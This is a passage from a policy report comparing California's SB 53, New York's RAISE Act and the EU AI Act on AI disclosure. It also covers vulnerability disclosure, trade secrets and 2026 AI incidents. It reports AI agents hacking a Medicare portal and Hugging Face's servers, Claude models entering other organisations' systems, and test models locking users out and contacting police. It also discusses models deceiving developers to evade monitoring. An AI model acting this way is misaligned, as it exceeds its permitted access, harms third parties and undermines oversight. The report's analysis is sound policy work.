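A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so promises that used to be voluntary are now enforceable, although the company still writes them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

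The other public document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement.

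"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can therefore leave out a test of whether its model deceives ordinary customers, unless the result bears on one of these dangers.

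"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, and handing it over mainly for evaluation does not count. Giving the government a model to test under the federal review would therefore not require a public report. Giving trusted partners early access probably would, because they use the model to secure their own systems. On the same reading, Anthropic had to publish a report on Mythos Preview once its partners had the model.

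### What goes to California's emergency office

Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal models a company should disclose, so two companies could send very different documents and both comply.

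Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents". The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

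Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a company's most capable model and nobody was hurt, this law would not require the company to tell the state.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An incident report need only give the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

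SB 53 exempts both kinds of document from disclosure under the California Public Records Act. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is strongest during an incident, but the exemption has no end date. The emergency office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to security and trade secrets.

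From January 2027, the emergency office must give the legislature and governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Officials also have a reason to keep the entries vague, because there are so few frontier developers that details could reveal which one was involved.

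Employees can also report confidentially under SB 53, which protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The new protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. The attorney general must produce an annual anonymised summary of the reports, so the public may learn of insiders' concerns but not which companies they worked for.

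### Redactions and the originals

SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents it requires them to publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

However, the law does not require the developer to show that information to anyone. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) compared bills in four states and found that only California's did not let the attorney general request the unredacted framework. None of the bills had an explicit procedure for contesting a redaction. Hattingh proposed that companies submit their redactions with reasons, and that the attorney general be able to challenge them after hearing from the company.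 The final version of SB 53 contains no such procedure, so the state would have to use its general powers, such as a subpoena, to see what a company had removed.

The duty to explain redactions also does not cover details left out of summaries. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a company that omits an awkward detail from a summary has not redacted anything, so readers see neither a sign of the omission nor a justification for it. Anthropic made this kind of omission when its public account of how much AI had sped up its research left out the uncertainty in the private version.

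SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an omission could make a summary misleading. But the law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. To prove a violation, the attorney general would usually need the full assessment, which the developer does not have to hand over.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

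New York began with a tougher law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original RAISE Act required developers to give their safety protocols to the authorities and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

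The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, including the definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident, the documents developers must publish, the grounds for redaction and the requirement to keep unredacted originals for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The act exempts these reports and summaries from New York's public-records law, even if the office passes them to another agency.

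A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The second condition prevents a company from postponing the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. A developer can ask to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, but in New York the office has to agree.

Large developers must also file a statement that identifies their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without this statement. California has no public register of developers, but New York's office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will at least know which ones accept that the law applies to them.

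The greatest difference may come later, because the New York office can write rules. The act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including on what companies must provide after an incident, so it could require more openness without a new vote in the legislature. The office's first annual report is due in January 2028, a year after California's, and must include any changes to the law that the office recommends.

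### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches that level or the developer learns that it will, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

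Most other information that the EU's AI Act requires from developers is confidential. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.

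Article 78 limits what officials may do with the information. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act must protect trade secrets, source code and national security, among other interests. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an agreement guarantees that those regulators will protect it.

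Unlike SB 53, Article 78 does not exempt whole categories of document from public requests. People can apply for Commission documents under a general EU law of 2001, and officials can refuse to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Applicants can therefore argue that the public interest outweighs the commercial interests, though they may well lose.

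The details are in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that follow the safety chapter send the AI Office their full safety framework. For each model with systemic risk, they also send a Model Report by the time they put the model on the EU market. The report contains the company's risk assessment, its reasons for going ahead and any reports from outside evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, it must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. A company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the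 AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers therefore may not withhold trade secrets from the regulator. The exception could matter if American officials classified something they found in their own review of the same model.

The public receives much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

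The Code sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident according to the kind of harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The cybersecurity category does not require deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so it covers events that a company could withhold from both California and New York.

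### The three laws side by side

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | Safety framework; transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Same as California, plus a list of large developers that have filed statements | Summary of training content; list of models with systemic risk; summaries of frameworks and Model Reports in some cases |
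| Confidential items | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Technical documentation; full frameworks and Model Reports; incident reports |
| Recipient of confidential items | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office; sometimes national authorities |
| Deadline for public or model report | By deployment | By deployment | By release in the EU, with a possible extension of 15 business days |
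| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can see the unredacted text | The developer; the state only through general powers such as a subpoena | Same as California, unless the office makes new rules | The AI Office |

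A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation in California or New York, but $300 million in the EU. Both state laws apply these penalties for disclosure failures only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

### What an outsider can learn

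In the hacking evaluation described earlier, an imaginary company's model crossed a threshold by succeeding in six of ten attempts. The company released the model only to vetted customers. That counts as deployment in California and New York, so the company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the result. The statutes do not specify how detailed the summary must be. The company might comply by stating that the model had crossed the threshold and that it had added safeguards, without giving the score.

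In the EU, the AI Office would receive the full assessment and could question the company about it. A reader in Europe might get only a high-level description, or nothing if the company decided that publication was unnecessary. That reader could still find the Californian report on the company's website, so California's law can inform the public in countries that have no such law. Californian officials would not see the confidential EU assessment unless someone passed it on.

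If the company instead kept the model for its own staff, neither state would require a public report on it. The company would describe its general approach to internal risks in its published framework and send the state offices a summary of any assessment it made. The public might not know that the model existed.

None of the laws lets the public see whether a particular company has reported an incident. A company that has filed no reports may have had no incidents, decided that an event did not qualify, or broken the law. The annual reports in California and New York will give combined figures, from which readers cannot tell these cases apart.

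### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

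The accusation was possible only because the framework and the account of the model were both public, so outsiders could compare them. Nobody outside the emergency office could make a similar comparison for the internal-use summaries.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a Mission Local article, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the incident rules. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. Because the hack did not qualify, the state's first annual report does not have to mention it either.

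This result follows from the law's definition of an incident. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. The category for deceptive models requires a model to deceive its own developer, and breaking into another company's servers does not meet that requirement. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law by January 2027, but only to the rules on which models and developers it covers, not to its definition of an incident.

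OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’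 in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the full range of incidents it knew about. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, California's chief law enforcement officer was still reading redacted documents four months after the hack, and SB 53 gave him no separate right to the originals. Johnson does not mention SB 53, so the case may rest entirely on other laws.

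*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, is more hopeful about the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and government bodies checking their claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 fit that description, since a watchdog group made the first accusation and the state's investigation followed an incident that was already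 public.

The EU's record is shorter because the AI Act delayed the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Developers also document much of their compliance in Model Reports that only the AI Office reads, so a lack of public disputes is weak evidence that they are complying.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the White House issued an executive order that sought to limit the impact of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and ending one would require a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the order came out, and California was still enforcing its own AI policies against OpenAI in November 2026, though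 perhaps under older laws.

If the federal government adopts incident reporting rules at least as strict as those in California and New York, the state offices may allow developers to follow the federal rules instead. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it. California would not, so its emergency office could stop receiving incident reports from any company that chose to follow the federal rules.

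SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a testing agreement with CAISI or the NSA barred a company from revealing a result that SB 53 required it to summarise, the company could argue that the agreement took priority. A federal agency might then be able to use a contract to keep a finding from Californians, without Congress changing the law. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent clause.

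## What publication puts at risk: security and trade secrets

California's and New York's laws allow companies to redact information on grounds such as cybersecurity and trade secrets. A company that would rather not publish a result can often cite one of these grounds, so it matters which of them reflect real harm from publication.

### Three kinds of harm

Publication can help attackers, help rivals or foreign states, or embarrass the company. When a criminal uses a published attack, people outside the company suffer. When a rival copies a training method, the company's owners bear most of the loss, although the public could also be harmed if the rival is careless or is a hostile government. An embarrassing result drives away customers or draws the regulator's attention, usually because the result is true.

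Publishing one document can embarrass a company, help its competitors, and help attackers, and the company will naturally cite the most respectable of these harms. A rough way to tell which one is behind an objection is to ask whether the company would still object if the facts were different. If it would gladly publish the same test with a better score, it is worried about embarrassment. If it would stop objecting once every competitor knew the information, the worry is commercial. A security objection would still apply in both cases, because a working attack on unpatched software is dangerous regardless of the score or what competitors know.

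Embarrassment can still discourage honest companies from publishing. In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described tests in which the model had been told to take the initiative and found its user doing something seriously wrong. It sometimes locked the user out of computer systems or emailed the press and the police. Some news coverage vilified the model, while developers that published no such tests escaped criticism. That is unfair to Anthropic, but the report put nobody outside the company in danger, so the unfairness is a reason to make every developer publish the same tests.

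### Coordinated disclosure and the PHP flaws

Computer security has a long-standing compromise for information that helps attackers, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maintainers and gives them time to release a fix before publishing. Anthropic's 90-day rule for the flaws that Mythos Preview found follows this practice.

The practice assumes that the flaw can be fixed and will stay secret until the fix is released. It also needs a deadline for publication, because otherwise a maintainer could keep the flaw secret and leave it unrepaired. The deadline also means that users eventually learn what they were exposed to.

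Researchers used AI to find two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker without an account take control of a server. Word of them leaked in October 2026, a day before the planned disclosure and fixes, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The PHP team released emergency updates on 21 October. Government agencies, media organisations and others took their sites offline that day as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026).

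Someone had already tried to use the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fixes came out. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) adds that mass activity began shortly after the release, when many servers were still running outdated versions. A fix can also help attackers, because PHP's code is public and anyone can compare the old and new versions to work out what the maintainers repaired.

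*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. Even if that is true, attackers caught up before users had a fix. Private reporting was still better than immediate publication, but AI makes such secrets harder to keep, because a criminal can use a similar model to find the same flaw without any leak, and this favours shorter deadlines.

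Faster fixes help only if operators can install them. InfoQ describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. An advance notice giving only the date of an important update would have let them prepare, though it would also have prompted attackers to start looking for the flaw.

### The encryption findings of late 2026

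Six weeks later, AI companies published some discoveries about encryption and withheld others. The published ones concern lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist future quantum computers, are based on hard mathematical problems about lattices.

On 16 November, Anthropic sent its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose a broken code. It also informed the US government. It published the results two weeks later, together with the panel's view of them. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption* that people online were by then already speculating that AI had made a breakthrough in code-breaking.

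The main result is a faster attack on certain "structured" lattices that works only on quantum computers. In the simplest case, the computation it needs grows roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the size of each structured component. Cryptographers had believed it would grow much faster. But the existing standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against these standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

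Publication therefore gave attackers nothing they could use. The panel expects others to improve the attack. Publication makes that easier, but it also gives designers time to develop alternatives while the attack is still impractical. The panel recommended standards based on more varied mathematics, and systems whose owners can replace one algorithm quickly. Its assessment also helped readers who could not judge the mathematics themselves and might otherwise have believed the rumours.

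Two days after Anthropic published, American officials issued a warning on a separate matter. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

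The agencies did not name the affected systems. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirming that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made unpublished findings. If so, Anthropic used both routes in the same week, and its choice is easy to defend because the attack it published was impractical, while the finding it withheld concerned encryption that people were relying on.

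The warning itself began to reveal the secret. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including all but two of the elliptic curves, mathematical objects that secure much of the web's traffic. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the list covered the common 256-bit curves but not RSA, an older method. He inferred the same day that someone had probably broken or seriously weakened these curves, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A quantum attack would be a significant threat only if there had also been great progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned no such progress.

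Other specialists were less sure. The agency had dropped P-256, the best known of these curves, from its approved list about a decade earlier, so leaving it out again proves little. But int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects further hints. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the technical sense cryptographers use. Google's Chrome browser also plans to stop trusting certain important P-256 keys in March 2027. No public paper confirms that P-256 is broken.

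Ordinary operators had less information. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), signed by eight large companies, supported the government's advice in two sentences and gave no details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said that his company had been briefed and that "we can't give you all the details yet". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should switch to post-quantum cryptography quickly.

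There is a good argument for hiding even the name of a vulnerable algorithm. In mathematics, knowing that an attack exists is a strong clue, because anyone with a capable model can tell it where to search. But once the NSA had published its list, foreign intelligence services could draw Valsorda's inference at least as well as he did. After that, keeping the method secret still protected operators, but keeping the name secret mainly hurt those who had to decide which of their systems to replace first.

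The withheld discovery fits coordinated disclosure in one respect, since replacement algorithms exist, but installing them everywhere will take years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and an American order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Switching also can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied and is storing until it can decrypt them.

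No official has announced a date for publishing the discovery. Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA, whose eavesdropping could benefit from weak encryption. The NSA's call for a rapid switch is evidence that it put defence first in this case. Publicly committing to a date for publication, or to a deadline for reviewing the secrecy, would be better evidence and would also give slow organisations a date to plan for.

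### Capabilities that nobody can patch

Software flaws are the easy case because a patch ends the danger for everyone who installs it. AI developers also find problems that can be fixed only partly, only slowly or not at all.

| Finding | Available repair | What can safely become public |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in someone else's software | A fix from the maintainers | Everything, once users have had time to install the fix |
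| Method for getting past a model's safeguards | New safeguards on models the developer runs itself | The method, once other developers have checked their models too |
| Weakness in widely used encryption | A worldwide change of algorithm | A warning at once; the attack after most users have switched |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make a weapon | Limits on access, which other models may soon make useless | Test scores and safeguards at once; dangerous outputs perhaps never |
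| Tendency to deceive users | Retraining, with uncertain results | Nearly everything at once |

Methods for getting past safeguards fit the old practice well if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can then protect every user at once, as OpenAI did after CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't update their copies, and a method may keep working for as long as anyone uses them.

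The 90-day deadline for disclosing software flaws suits dangerous capabilities poorly, because it is meant to allow time for a fix. A model that can plan a cyberattack is working as its developer built it, so there is no fault to remove, and training it to refuse leaves the ability in place for anyone who gets past the refusal. However, reading a report about a capability does not give someone that capability, whereas a full description of a software flaw is often enough to exploit it. Developers therefore have less reason to delay the general result and more reason to withhold specific outputs indefinitely.

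Whoever finds a software flaw is usually not the one who maintains the software, and can threaten to publish if the maintainer does nothing. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model is both finder and maintainer, so nobody outside can set a deadline. A government tester could set one if its agreement with the developer allowed it to publish after a fixed period. For material that may never be safe to publish, the agreement could instead require the developer to justify continued secrecy every year to someone who has read the material.

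### How far trade secrets reach

The laws also protect trade secrets that attackers could not use. Hattingh explains that information usually has to meet two requirements to count as a trade secret. The company must keep it secret, for example through security measures and confidentiality agreements, and outsiders must not already know it. It must also be commercially valuable because it is secret, so that it would lose value if a competitor learned it.

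Much of what an AI company knows could qualify as a trade secret, including its computing power, training data, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that it has achieved a certain capability might qualify. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workplace diversity figures and the algorithms that American courts use in sentencing.

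Hattingh fears that claims this broad could make the transparency laws much less effective, and some of those claims would be valid. Suppose a developer invents an efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer could redact the whole description and still comply, and readers couldn't judge whether the model had passed a demanding test. Other claims would be doubtful, but often only a court settles whether something is a trade secret, so a developer with an arguable case can redact first and may never have to prove it.

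The kinds of harm from publishing a poor safety score can be hard to separate. Embarrassment alone does not make the score a trade secret, because keeping it secret must give the company some advantage over competitors. But the company could argue that competitors would learn from the failure which safeguard to avoid.

Hattingh's main remedy is a public-interest exception. A company could not cite trade secrecy to remove information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. It could still redact for security, and the law could list items that always stay secret, such as model weights. His proposed procedure for challenging redactions would enforce the exception. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges, and members of the public can petition for one.

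Under the exception, a company would have less reason to pay for inventing its best safety tests, because it would have to reveal them. The exception still seems worthwhile for tests, because the public gains if competitors copy a good one. It is harder to justify for a technique that also improves the product, where a confidential report to a regulator could meet most of the need for disclosure.

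Delay could make the exception harder to adopt. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets count as property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish, without compensation, pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy. Data submitted after the law stopped making that promise was not protected. The Court based this distinction on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court found that the tobacco company Philip Morris had such an expectation about its ingredients, even without an explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret.

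SB 53 became law without a public-interest exception, so developers may later argue that they, too, had come to rely on secrecy. A state could avoid part of this problem by making disclosure a condition of receiving a benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits. Hattingh's fear of excessive redaction was a prediction about draft bills, and outsiders still can't easily test it.

### Safety research that companies keep to themselves

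Critics also accuse developers of using danger as an excuse to withhold research that could make everyone's models safer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of publishing work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

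If the accusation is right, teams at different companies waste time repeating each other's work, and a competitor may release a more capable model without a safety technique that already exists. Something similar has happened with self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that manufacturers were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

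Companies can fairly object that writing a paper takes researchers away from other work and that many internal results are too small to justify it. Some safety research also speeds up the development of more powerful models. For example, developers first used human ratings to train models to behave as people wanted, but the same technique made chatbots commercially successful and drew more money into building stronger ones. Companies can instead share results privately through the Frontier Model Forum, though this doesn't help researchers at universities.

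This reply explains why much work goes unpublished, but it doesn't explain withholding a paper because it makes a product look worse than a competitor's. An outside reader with access to the draft could tell these cases apart, but the public doesn't see the draft. An embargo on "strategic" papers applies to both kinds.

OpenAI has extended the argument from danger to the research itself. int08h quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The caution is understandable, since a company that finds a break before anyone can install a replacement has to guard a very dangerous secret. But other people will keep looking for breaks, and some of them will not warn anyone if they find one.

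The Cryptography Incident Review Group urges AI companies to examine today's encryption with cryptographers and to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Such a record helps defenders decide which systems to trust and gives attackers little useful information. For example, Anthropic reported finding no better attack on the mainstream unstructured lattice systems, and the group treated this as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

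int08h expects OpenAI's pause to be temporary and worries about what will replace it, given the American government's history of controlling cryptography. In the 1980s the NSA sought a standing committee to review academic papers on the subject before publication. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. The engineer Phil Karn found that he could freely export a printed book of encryption code, but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. Anyone abroad who bought the book could type it in.

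## Whether companies tell governments about incidents in time

Supporters of confidential disclosure assume that companies will report promptly and fully if their reports stay private. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into or misused other organisations' systems during tests and internal work. The dates in these cases provide a partial check on that assumption. They are given below in American time, except for the Medicare notice, which is in Australian time.

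| Incident | Date of the incident | Company's discovery | Notice to the affected organisation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's servers | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
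| Claude models in three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

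OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told no one affected for another 29 days, then emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email in a routine check the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and informed the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Officials could have moved faster, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay.

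The email was fairly frank once it came. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, listed what the model had read, and offered a briefing with evidence. OpenAI had found no sign that the model reached patient records. Two weeks later, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

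OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and conceded that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's account, OpenAI had meant to send a detailed report after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This account supports the Frontier Model Forum's request for deadlines that a company can meet without knowing the root cause. Services Australia could have started looking for the flaw in August with much less information than the email contained.

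The blog also cites a Guardian report that Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it. If he did, the argument that companies will be candid with governments in private looks weaker, because a closed meeting with a head of government is among the most confidential settings for disclosure.

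Australians learned of the breach when their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed it at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI apologized after the speech, and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Albanese said that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public.

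### Hugging Face published first

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion within about a day of discovering it, much faster than in the Medicare case. But Hugging Face had already announced, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company said it had told law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible.

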